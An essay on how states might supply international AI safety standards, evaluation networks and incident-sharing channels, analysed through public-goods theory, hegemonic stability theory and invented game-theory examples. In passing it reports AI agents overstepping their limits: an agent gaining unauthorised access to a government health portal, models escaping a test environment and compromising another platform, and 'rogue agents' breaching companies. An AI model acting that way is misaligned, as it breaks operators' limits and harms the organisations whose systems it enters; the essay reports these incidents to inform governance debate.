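# Who will provide international AI safety standards, evaluation bodies and incident sharing when no state is dominant

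## What is being provided, and why states might not provide it

Much of the cooperation between governments to limit the harms of artificial intelligence takes three forms: common standards for testing AI models, bodies or networks that evaluate models for several countries, and channels for sharing information about AI incidents. Each requires money and expert staff, and some require governments to share information they would rather keep private. Each also benefits states that contribute nothing. A government can solve this problem within its own country by taxing everyone, but no authority can tax states, so some state has to volunteer. Scholars of international relations have argued for half a century over whether any will when no single state is dominant.

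### The three arrangements

AI harms cross borders because people in one country use models that companies in another country build and run, and because a criminal or a malfunctioning system can reach computers almost anywhere. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national rules may therefore fail to protect even the country that makes them. In June 2026, for example, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing its records after a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. It told the Australian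 government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox.

A common testing standard gives evaluators in different countries the same method, so they can interpret each other's results. One example is ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a specification for judging the quality, including the safety, of systems that answer written prompts with generated text. It covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to learn how it fails. Singapore proposed the specification, and a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is responsible for it. ISO lists it as under development. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended the committee's April 2026 meeting.

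The main example of international model evaluation is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. Members also run joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes one, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, that examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or can be used for fraud and cyberattacks.

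The newest arrangement is an incident channel between the two strongest AI powers. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later described the channel as a direct line for the two governments to notify each other of serious incidents. He added that they also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

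### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as international examples. Countries that spent nothing on the campaign against smallpox are as free of the disease today as those that paid for it. Many people can also share a club good, but its owners can exclude outsiders, as a satellite network operator or an academic journal publisher can.

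The arrangements for AI safety include some of each. Anyone can use a testing method once its text is public, as the NAAIMES guide is. The network's joint tests are closer to a club good, because the members decide what to share. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold details that would help someone make a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. The American-Chinese channel is a club good with two members. But if a warning through it let one government stop a runaway AI agent before the agent reached a third country, that country would benefit too, and neither Washington nor Beijing could exclude it from that benefit.

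Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it, and it need not involve bad faith. Suppose a government is deciding whether to help fund a body that will publish safety evaluations for everyone. If enough other governments fund it, this one will get the evaluations anyway. If too few do, its contribution may be wasted. Holding back looks cheaper in both cases, and if every government reasons this way, the body never opens, although all of them wanted it. The reasoning is weaker for a government whose money would decide whether the body opens, and much of the theoretical disagreement is about how often a government is in that position.

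Blomquist and colleagues find the same pattern among companies. A developer that spends more on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, so the market supplies too little safety. This matters to states because companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments can agree to share test results and incident reports, but companies hold most of the models and incident records.

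Clubs can counter free riding by admitting only those who contribute. In AI safety, though, this may shut out the state whose developers most need to follow the members' testing methods.

Cost is only part of the reason states hold back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points to competition, which can deter institutions from adopting stronger safeguards they would prefer, because they fear losing ground to others that move faster. A government may likewise worry that what it shares will help a rival catch up. President Trump expressed this worry after the September summit, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and putting the American lead at a year or more, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel, continue trade and military talks* (2026). Unlike a free rider, which is happy for others to pay for the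 good, a state with this worry may prefer that nobody share at all, and an offer to cover its costs would not change its mind.

Researchers disagree about how far the worry applies to safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, argues that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders yet collaborate on safety information and standards, and it suggests that AI rivals could likewise share risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods. The comparison is a little generous, since aircraft makers answer to regulators that can ground their planes, and no authority has that kind of power over AI developers worldwide. Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that some safety measures also advance a model's capabilities,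 and others need advanced capabilities to work at all, so a state cannot always share the safety work without also sharing capabilities. Both positions can be right about different kinds of safety work. A method for writing up test results reveals little, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could reveal a lot.

### Leading states and multipolar worlds

A leading state, or hegemon, has far more resources than any other state and can supply or enforce common arrangements alone. Being ahead in a technology does not by itself make a state a hegemon. A country could be two years ahead in AI and still have no means of making a rival's companies submit to its tests.

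A multipolar world is one in which several states have major power and none dominates. Europe between the Napoleonic Wars and the Crimean War is a standard example. Its great powers met regularly to deal with common affairs, and none could dictate to the others. A single field can also be multipolar. A state might dominate world finance but be one of several powers in shipping or AI.

Scholars disagree about how power is distributed in the 2020s. Some still see the United States as the one dominant power, others see a bipolar world of the United States and China, and others see power spreading among several states. Two powers may find it easier to strike a bargain than five would. But with either two powers or several, the problem of who pays for the arrangements remains, because no single state can supply them and make everyone else comply.

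### What counts as provided

Two people can disagree about whether states have provided a particular AI safety arrangement simply because they use different tests.

The most lenient is the existence test, which an arrangement passes once governments have agreed a text or opened a body. AI does well on this test. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, listed the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain and the Hiroshima AI Process of the Group of Seven (G7) with its code of conduct, among other texts. It found that guidance was outpacing implementation, and that there were enough organisations but too few ways for them to work together. There has been progress since 2023, when Ho and colleagues found early standard-setting at ISO and IEC but little help with applying standards and little oversight or certification.

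Under the participation test, an arrangement counts only if the main AI states take part, above all the United States and China. NAAIMES includes the United States but not China. Both countries send delegates to the ISO/IEC committee, and they are the only two participants in the incident channel.

The conduct test is the strictest. An arrangement passes only if it changes how governments or developers behave, for example if a company delays a release after a bad evaluation or reports an incident it would otherwise have kept quiet. The test is also the hardest to apply, because it requires judging what governments or developers would have done without the arrangement.

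Incident reporting shows how far apart the tests can be. Several jurisdictions already require developers to report AI incidents, yet GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that the public had learned of the recent ones by other routes, such as independent research and disclosures by AI firms and by companies that rogue agents had breached. The channel between Washington and Beijing faces a similar difficulty. No US federal law obliges AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents, and *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, argues that leading companies in both countries do not give their governments the information that the channel would carry. The channel could therefore exist, with both powers taking part, and carry little information.

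Conduct can also change without an international agreement. In October 2026 OpenAI promised to alert Singapore's agencies and organisations as soon as it was confident that an incident had affected them, though The Straits Times noted that the company did not commit to a deadline. Such a promise has some value to Singapore, but OpenAI decides how to interpret it, and it does not help countries that lack the standing to ask for one.

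*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* adds that shared arrangements work only if they cover the actors and activities that create the hazard. Every major state could join a scheme and obey it while the dangerous cases fell outside its terms. Something like this happened in California, where officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Ten states and one evaluation body

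An invented example makes the theories easier to compare. Ten states could set up a shared body to evaluate AI models. It would cost 30 units and bring them benefits worth 100 in total, leaving them 70 better off as a group.

The body needs the full 30, and a smaller sum buys nothing. Its evaluations are a public good, so every state receives its benefit whether or not it paid. Nobody can force a state to contribute, and each government compares only its own benefit with its own payment. The distribution of benefits among states varies.

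| | States that benefit most | Other states | Total benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 state receives 40 | 9 states share 60 | 100 | 30 |
| World B | 4 states receive 20 each | 6 states share 20 | 100 | 30 |

In world A, one state has far more at stake than any other, while in world B, four states matter equally. Who would pay for the body in each world, and would anyone build it in world B?

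Theorists of cooperation have given four broad answers to the larger question behind the example. According to hegemonic stability theory, open and stable international arrangements need one leading state to supply them. Critics of the theory reply that a small group of states can supply them together if each gains enough to justify its contribution. Others say the answer depends on the kind of good, because some goods need only one large contribution while others fail if a single state neglects its part. A fourth group expects many institutions, because rival powers will each found their own and leave the remaining states to choose between competing standards, evaluators and reporting channels.

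## The view that one leading state is needed

Hegemonic stability theory combines an argument about groups that the American economist Mancur Olson made in 1965 with an account of the Great Depression that the economic historian Charles Kindleberger published in 1973. The political scientist Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980 and later became one of its main critics.

### A state with enough at stake

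In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that large groups of people or firms often fail to act on a common interest because each member receives only a tiny share of the benefit, too little to justify paying for it. The exception is what he called a "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains so much that it would pay the whole cost itself. Such a group can get its public good without agreement or enforcement.

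World A of the ten-state example is a privileged group. The evaluation body costs 30 and the large state gains 40 from it, so the large state will fund it even if nobody else contributes, because it ends up 10 better off than with no body. The other nine states share benefits of 60, an average of 6.7 each. None of them would fund the body alone, and none has a reason to contribute once the large state has paid. The ten states together end up 70 better off, but 60 of that goes to the nine free riders.

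The large state might try to bargain by announcing that it will pay 12 only if the others raise 18. But the others know that it would rather pay 30 than go without, so they have little reason to believe the threat. Olson described the result as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A large state can escape it by binding itself in advance not to pay unless the others pay more. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay overdue United Nations dues only if the UN cut the American share of its budget, and the UN then lowered that share from 25 to 22 per cent.

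The argument does not require the state that gains 40 to be powerful. It could be a middling state with many AI users and a small army, as long as it has 30 to spend.

Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied the reasoning to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). Deterring a Soviet attack protected every member. Each government would buy forces until the last unit cost as much as it was worth to its own country, ignoring the benefit to its allies. The largest ally, with the most to protect, would buy a great deal, and smaller allies would then be so well protected that they bought little themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 the larger members did tend to spend a larger share of their national income on defence.

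Their model also predicts that the group will get too little of the good. One large payer can be enough to open an institution but still leave it much smaller than its users would like. Suppose the evaluation body in world A could add a programme for testing AI agents at a cost of 20. The programme would bring benefits of 40, of which the large state would receive 16. The group would gain 20 overall, but the large state would lose 4 by paying for it alone, so the programme never starts.

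The NATO figures may also reflect American aims outside Europe, since part of the spending served those aims and was never a contribution to the allies. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the overpayment by large members had faded by the mid-1970s. They linked the change to NATO's greater reliance on conventional forces, which protect the country that fields them more than they protect its allies. This fits Olson's basic assumption that states act in their own interest, but it weakens the prediction that the biggest state will overpay. A government that tests AI models mainly for its own national security may pay for a lot of testing and share only some of the results.

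### A leader in a crisis

Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, keep lending abroad when other economies weakened, and supply cash in a banking panic. By 1981 he had added some management of exchange rates and some coordination of countries' monetary policies. He preferred to call this role "leadership" or "responsibility", and disliked the word "hegemony".

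Britain had done much of this work before the First World War. Kindleberger (1986), in *International Public Good without International Government*, credited British lending with moderating the financial crises of 1825, 1836, 1847, 1866 and 1907. By 1929 Britain no longer had the means. The United States did, but its investors had cut their lending abroad in 1928, Congress raised tariffs in 1930, and President Roosevelt refused in 1933 to join a plan to steady the main currencies.

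Leadership requires both ability and willingness, and a state can have one without the other. Ability comes from resources, such as a large market or deep reserves, while willingness depends on whether the people who decide expect to gain. Those people may not be the ones who benefit. The United States probably had a great deal to gain from a stable world economy in 1930, but members of Congress answered to producers who wanted tariffs. Olson's arithmetic can go wrong because it treats a state as a single actor that knows its own benefit. A state could stand to gain 40 from a shared evaluation body, and its government could still refuse to pay 30.

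Kindleberger also insisted that the job belonged to one country, saying "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". Michael Webb and Stephen Krasner explain the reasoning in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989): small and medium-sized states are all tempted to leave the task to others, so a world of only such states will have too little stability. Kindleberger feared that even two or three strong states would each leave a crisis to the others.

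The banking crisis of 1931 is good evidence for this view. In May, Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, announced heavy losses. Several central banks put together a loan, but it was too small. France would lend more only if Austria gave up its plan for a customs union with Germany. The Bank of England made a short-term emergency loan alone, but it had little to spare. The panic spread to Germany and then to London, and in September Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold.

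Historians and economists dispute both halves of this record. On the nineteenth century, Barry Eichengreen concluded in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) that the theory helps somewhat to explain why the gold standard ran smoothly, but that much of the evidence does not fit it. (Under the gold standard, countries exchanged their currencies for gold at fixed rates.) Britain needed help to play its part. During the Baring crisis of 1890, when a leading London bank nearly failed, the Bank of England borrowed gold from the Bank of France. French gold also supported London in 1907, one of the crises on Kindleberger's list. This help may have come because London was the centre of the system, as a defender of the theory could reply, but Britain in this period still looks more like a leader with partners than one acting alone.

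Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Depression of the 1930s mostly on the US central bank, which let the American money supply fall by about a third. In their account, the United States needed to manage its own economy competently, and whether it led the world economy was irrelevant. Eichengreen's later work blamed the gold standard. Countries defending their gold reserves had to keep interest rates high in a depression, and those that left gold early recovered sooner. A leader strong enough to keep everyone on gold might therefore have prolonged the slump. This is a serious objection to treating leadership as good in itself, because a leader stabilises whatever rules it favours. A single dominant evaluator of AI models could likewise spread a bad test as easily as a good one.

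Robert Gilpin (1987) wrote in *The Political Economy of International Relations* that nobody could prove or disprove the theory, because there had been only two leading states of the relevant kind, nineteenth-century Britain and the United States after 1945. He added that the leader must itself be committed to open markets and that the other major powers must share an interest in them, because the leader "can encourage but cannot compel other powerful states" to follow the rules. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the leader's contribution from the effects of these other conditions.

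Gilpin argued that without a leader, an open international trading system with common rules would not flourish. He did not think, as critics sometimes suppose, that trade would stop. The matching claim about AI would be that states without a leader will still write standards and test models, but that those standards and tests will be partial, closed to some countries or easy to ignore.

Kindleberger's functions have no exact counterpart in AI safety, but his emphasis on crises applies fairly well. Although a committee can spend three years on a testing standard, someone may need to act within hours of a control incident, in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The responder would have to examine the model and warn the affected governments, including those that had paid nothing towards the response.

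### Paying and making others pay

Following Olson, Gilpin argued that states will supply too little of a public good unless one actor accepts a disproportionate share of the cost or some agency forces the users to pay. He gave more attention to leaders that make others pay than Kindleberger, who had mostly described a leader that pays the cost itself. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin described dominant states as providing security and order and drawing revenue from those who benefit.

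World A illustrates the difference. The table again assumes that the large state gains 40 and the nine others 60, and varies only who pays for the body.

| Who pays | Large state's net gain | Net gain of the nine others together |
|---|---|---|
| The large state pays all 30 | 10 | 60 |
| All ten pay in proportion to their benefits (12 from the large state, 18 from the others) | 28 | 42 |
| The large state collects 45 from the others, spends 30 on the body and keeps 15 | 55 | 15 |

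The body opens whichever way the states pay for it, and the total gain is always 70. Even when the large state keeps a profit, the others are better off than with no body, so they might accept this arrangement.

A large state can also make a body possible by forcing others to contribute. If the body cost 30 and the large state gained only 25 from it, that state would not pay the full cost. If it could collect 6 from the others, it would pay the remaining 24 and gain 1.

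The leader needs some way to collect contributions from other states. Gilpin listed several, and the most important for AI is probably the leader's large domestic market, which it can open to friendly states and close to unfriendly ones. It can also cut off finance or technology. Gilpin warned that a leader can use the same tools to exploit its position.

*Atlas Unburdened* (The American Prospect, 1990) applied the complaint that leaders serve themselves to the free-trade order after 1945. American manufacturers and bankers expected to gain from the freest possible movement of goods and money, and American diplomats could offer Cold War allies entry to the world's biggest market. By the article's own account, allies gained too, which is the usual reply to the complaint. Gilpin added that a leader must show some restraint, because other states will withdraw their support once they see its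 actions as merely selfish.

The strength of this reply depends on what the nine others would get without the leader. In the table they would get nothing, so 15 for them looks acceptable. But if several states could build the body together on fairer terms, which the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 is sometimes possible, the leader's offer is a poor one.

A leader that pays, however, may not last. Gilpin expected the costs of leadership to grow and the leader's public to tire of free riders, while open markets helped rivals catch up. He thought existing arrangements could survive this for some time, as the nineteenth-century ones outlasted Britain's peak, because they are easier to maintain than to create. Kindleberger inferred that arrangements for new problems are hard to create while a leader is declining. Even the World Health Organization, whose benefits were clear to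 every country, had taken eighty years to set up. This is discouraging for AI safety, where most of the arrangements are new.

### Calls for American leadership on AI

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies asked the United States to take the lead. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

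The body Hassabis proposed would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model and test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies would provide most of its funding. At first they would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis wrote that the rule could cover models from any country, including openly released ones. He hoped that other countries would then agree on shared international standards, using the American effort as a starting point. He wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

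OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, preferred an international approach from the outset. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he favoured a US-led forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI set out a fuller position on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which includes the heading "The United States should lead".

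OpenAI's reasons resemble those of hegemonic stability theory. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* lists collective action problems, fragmented national rules and uneven technical expertise among the difficulties that the company hoped global standards would solve. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reports that OpenAI called the United States "well positioned to lead" because it was at the forefront of AI and had an influential role in global networks of finance, trade, defence and technology. Besides this argument from ability, OpenAI appealed to American self-interest, warning that without American leadership a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" would take hold.

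*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal would run through national industry bodies and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and would build on the existing network of AI safety institutes. The standards would cover how to measure the automation of AI research, when a human must review it, and how to classify and report incidents. The terms were mild, with no licences or compulsory review before release, and each government would decide whether to write the standards into its own law.

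The two proposals call for different kinds of leader. Under Hassabis's plan, the US government would rely heavily on compulsion, using access to its market much as Gilpin described. Companies would cover most of the costs, and people in other countries would benefit from the tests without paying. Under OpenAI's plan, the United States would organise the work without compelling anyone. A country whose developers ignored the standards would still be safer because other developers followed them, so free riding would remain possible unless customers or insurers insisted on compliance.

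Hassabis's proposal would put stronger pressure on developers, but only on those who want American customers. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home could skip the tests without losing much business, and people outside the United States could still download an open model that had failed the tests.

Neither proposal is good evidence that a leader is necessary. Hassabis claimed only that the United States was well placed to take the first step, which is consistent with a group of states sharing the work. OpenAI came closer to the full theory when it predicted fragmentation without American leadership, but its prediction is weak evidence because the company has a stake in the outcome.

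The natural objection to both plans is that Google and OpenAI have a stake in them, since the evaluators would test their models, among others. OpenAI said that the standards should not favour particular companies or countries, but its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* had described American state and federal rules as the foundation for a "US-led global AI framework". Other countries would be joining a framework that Americans had designed around American law.

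Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards. They compare its funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose keeping industry money away from the writing of safety specifications and reserving seats for allied governments from the start. These changes would probably make the body easier for allies to accept, but Washington would lose some control, and the arrangement would move some way from a single leader towards a group. The proposal offers nothing to China, one of the powerful states that Gilpin thought a leader could encourage but not compel.

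The White House was interested in at least part of this. Nguyen and her co-authors cite a Bloomberg report that, three days after Hassabis published his plan, officials were reviewing a proposal on the same model. But an American regulator would fall far short of international leadership. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

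## The view that a small group of states is enough

No state in world B would build the evaluation body alone, because even a large state would pay 30 for a benefit of 20. Kindleberger would have expected each state to leave the job to the others. But if two large states paid 15 each, both would be 5 better off.

### The smallest group that gains

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) bases its critique of the theory on this possibility. Snidal argued that the theory's supporters have to assume both that the arrangements are public goods and that states cannot act together to supply them. If states can act together, supply by a leader is only a special case of cooperation. Snidal used the economist Thomas Schelling's term "k-group" for the smallest group that gains from supplying a good even if everyone else free rides. World A has a k-group of one, the large state. World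 B has a k-group of two, which can be any two of the four large states. The six small states would not gain even if they all supplied the good together, because they would put in 30 and get back 20.

| Who pays for the body in world B | Net gain of each large state that pays | Net gain of each large state that does not pay | Net gain of the six small states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 |
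| Two large states pay 15 each | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| All four large states pay 7.5 each | 12.5 | – | 20 |
| All ten pay in proportion to their benefits | 14 | – | 14 |

Once two states have agreed to pay, neither has a reason to stop, because the other's 15 can't fund the body alone and the state that left would lose its gain of 5. The two large states that aren't paying have no reason to contribute either, since the body is already open. This outcome is stable, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own choice. The outcome in which nobody pays is also stable, because a state that offered 15 by itself would get nothing for it, and a state that offered 30 would lose 10.

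The hard part is settling who pays. A large state gains 20 if it stays out and 5 if it pays, so all four have a reason to wait. Suppose they had to decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to promise 15 or nothing. They would get their money back if the body failed to open, but not if more of them paid than were needed. If all four are equally likely to promise, the only probability at which none would want to change is about 23 per cent. The body would then open less than a quarter of the time, although all ten states want it.

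Snidal concluded that a leader's decline can leave the group better off and divide the costs more fairly. The division can become fairer because a large state in world B, unlike the large state in world A, can credibly refuse to cover the costs alone.

A small group may also provide more of the good than a single dominant state would. The programme for testing AI agents, which would cost 20 and bring benefits of 40, never started in world A because the large state would have received only 16. In world B each large state would receive 8, so three of them could pay for the programme and share a gain of 4. This comparison slightly favours world B, because the large state in world A could have recruited two smaller ones to help cover the cost. But supporters of hegemonic stability theory assume that such recruiting cannot happen, and Snidal objected to that assumption.

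Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can outlast a leader, but they thought Snidal's defence of the point was ill-founded and offered a different model to support it. The arithmetic of world B also has an obvious gap, because it shows that two payers would gain but not how they would find each other.

### Institutions and the weight of the future

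Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is the best-known attempt to fill that gap. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) had already set out the approach, which explains regimes (agreed rules and procedures in a field such as trade) by what self-interested states would rationally want. Keohane later traced the idea to a talk by Kindleberger on transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing a deal.

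Keohane accepted that states look after themselves and have no government above them, but he argued that they would still want institutions. Members of a standing body can negotiate a scale of contributions once and reuse it, instead of fighting every year over who pays. If the body publishes its accounts, every member can see who is behind on payments. Reputation also matters because the same governments meet on many issues, and one that defaults on its evaluation dues may find the others warier when it wants something on trade or policing.

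*After Hegemony* is better at explaining how arrangements survive than how they begin. Keohane granted that American dominance had helped create the main economic institutions after 1945, and argued that other states had good reasons to keep them going once that dominance faded. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* extends the idea to a few great powers that act jointly as a "group hegemon". Their power and worldwide interests qualify them for the role, but without an institution they still mistrust each other, lack good information and are tempted to break promises that become inconvenient.

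Reputation matters only to a government that cares about later dealings, and game theorists can calculate how much it has to care. Suppose two states decide each year whether to share their AI incident reports in full. If both share, each gets 3, the reward for cooperating (R). If both hold back, each gets 1, the punishment (P). If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, the temptation (T). In this prisoner's dilemma, a state does better in any single year by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and get 1, although they would prefer 3.

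The calculation changes if the two states expect to meet every year and each will share until the other cheats, then hold back for good. Let d be the weight a state puts on next year's results compared with this year's, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (equal weight). Sharing for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + d/(1 − d). Sharing is at least as good when

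d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a d of 0.6, sharing is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

The condition is harder to meet in AI than the example suggests. The weight d reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the relationship will still matter. A government that discounts next year by only a tenth, but sees an even chance that it will no longer need its partner by then, has a d of 0.45 and will cheat. A larger gain from cheating raises the d required, so if T were 9, d would have to reach 0.75. If a state can conceal its cheating for three years, the condition becomes d³ ≥ 0.5, which requires a d of about 0.79. This arithmetic explains Keohane's interest in information, because a shared body that quickly uncovers withheld reports makes cooperation possible between less patient governments.

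A high d makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two states each expect the other to hold back, neither gains by sharing alone, so both will hold back indefinitely.

### How large a voluntary group can grow

Two states watching each other is a favourable case for cooperation. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines treaties among many countries when no outside authority can enforce them. Each member must then prefer staying to leaving, and the other members must be willing to carry out any punishment, even though it may hurt them too. In one of the paper's two models, countries settle the membership, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all at once, and in the other they meet repeatedly. In both, a treaty improves little on having no treaty when many countries share the resource.

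Another invented example shows why. Ten equal states each decide how much testing of AI models to do. Each unit of testing by any state is worth 1 to every state. A state's costs are half the square of the number of units it does, so one unit costs 0.5 and four cost 8. A state acting alone does one unit. States in a group count the benefit to all the group's members, so each member of a group of three does three units and each member of a group of four does four. If a member leaves, the rest do less testing but keep cooperating.

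| States in the group | Testing by each member | Total testing by all ten states | Net gain of a member | Net gain of that state if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A state in a group of two is worse off if it leaves, and a state in a group of three is equally well off either way. In a group of four or more, a state is better off leaving. The largest stable group therefore has three members. It raises total testing from 10 units to 16, but the ten states would be best off with 100.

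In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found the same limit for identical countries cutting carbon emissions. Only groups of two or three last, however many countries there are, which he called the "small coalition paradox". Agreements tend to have either few members or many members who promise little more than they would have done anyway.

The result is consistent with world B because the two examples differ in what happens when a member leaves. World B's body needs the full 30, so a payer that leaves shuts it down and ends up worse off. In the testing example, the others keep testing and the leaver keeps most of the benefit. Real cooperation on AI evaluation probably has features of both, since a joint institute cannot open on half its budget, but governments can always reduce how much testing it does.

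Nordhaus's remedy was to penalise countries that leave. He distinguished internal penalties, in which countries punish a cheat by changing their own behaviour on the same problem, from external ones, which affect an unrelated part of the relationship, such as a duty on a country's other exports after it breaches a whaling treaty. His proposed Climate Club would use external penalties. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, say 25 dollars a tonne of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would draw in most countries as long as the target price was no higher than 50 dollars a tonne.

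The penalty for leaving has to grow with the group's ambitions. In the testing example, a member of the group of four gains 1.5 by leaving, so a small penalty would keep it in, but a member of the group of ten gains 31.5 and would need a much larger one.

Trade suits this purpose because market access is a club good: states can exclude others from their markets. Critics of hegemonic stability theory had used this fact to dispute the assumption that free trade is a public good. Gowa answered them, along with critics of two other premises, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*.

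Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agreed that a treaty must enforce both membership and compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Governments may not carry out a threat that hurts their own importers, and the targeted countries may see it as bullying. He preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The AI equivalent might be one agreement on reporting control incidents and another on testing models for help with biological weapons, each with the lightest penalty that would keep its members from leaving.

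### Certifying countries and closing markets

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposing an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards. It would certify countries, rather than companies, that wrote the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the developers, so a state with leading companies would not have to admit foreign inspectors who might take the companies' secrets. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

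Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. Aviation already works partly this way. The US regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country does not meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, and China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

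Enforcement is itself a public good, because the country that refuses to trade bears the cost while everyone benefits from the pressure. Trager and his co-authors therefore suggested making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that went on trading with an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. They acknowledged that such an agreement would take more political will to launch, and that the departure of a few key markets, perhaps even one, could lead others to leave as well. They thought a small group might have to start it and add members over time.

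Trager (2026) renewed the case in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, after a year of control incidents. His new version needs no treaty. A summit declaration would be enough to found the body, and he thought governments could build it within months. Its standards might require developers to accept third-party monitoring and safety evaluations, and might allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict oversight and with a way to stop the process. To check whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, the body could read American laws and executive orders instead of sending inspectors to California.

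Checking a country's laws is easy, but it shows only that the country has adopted a rule. A government could pass every required law and enforce none, meeting the existence test but failing the conduct test. Trager also proposes that the body collect data from the companies that supply computing power to frontier developers. This seems the more valuable check, since a developer would find it hard to hide a large training run from the firm that hosts it.

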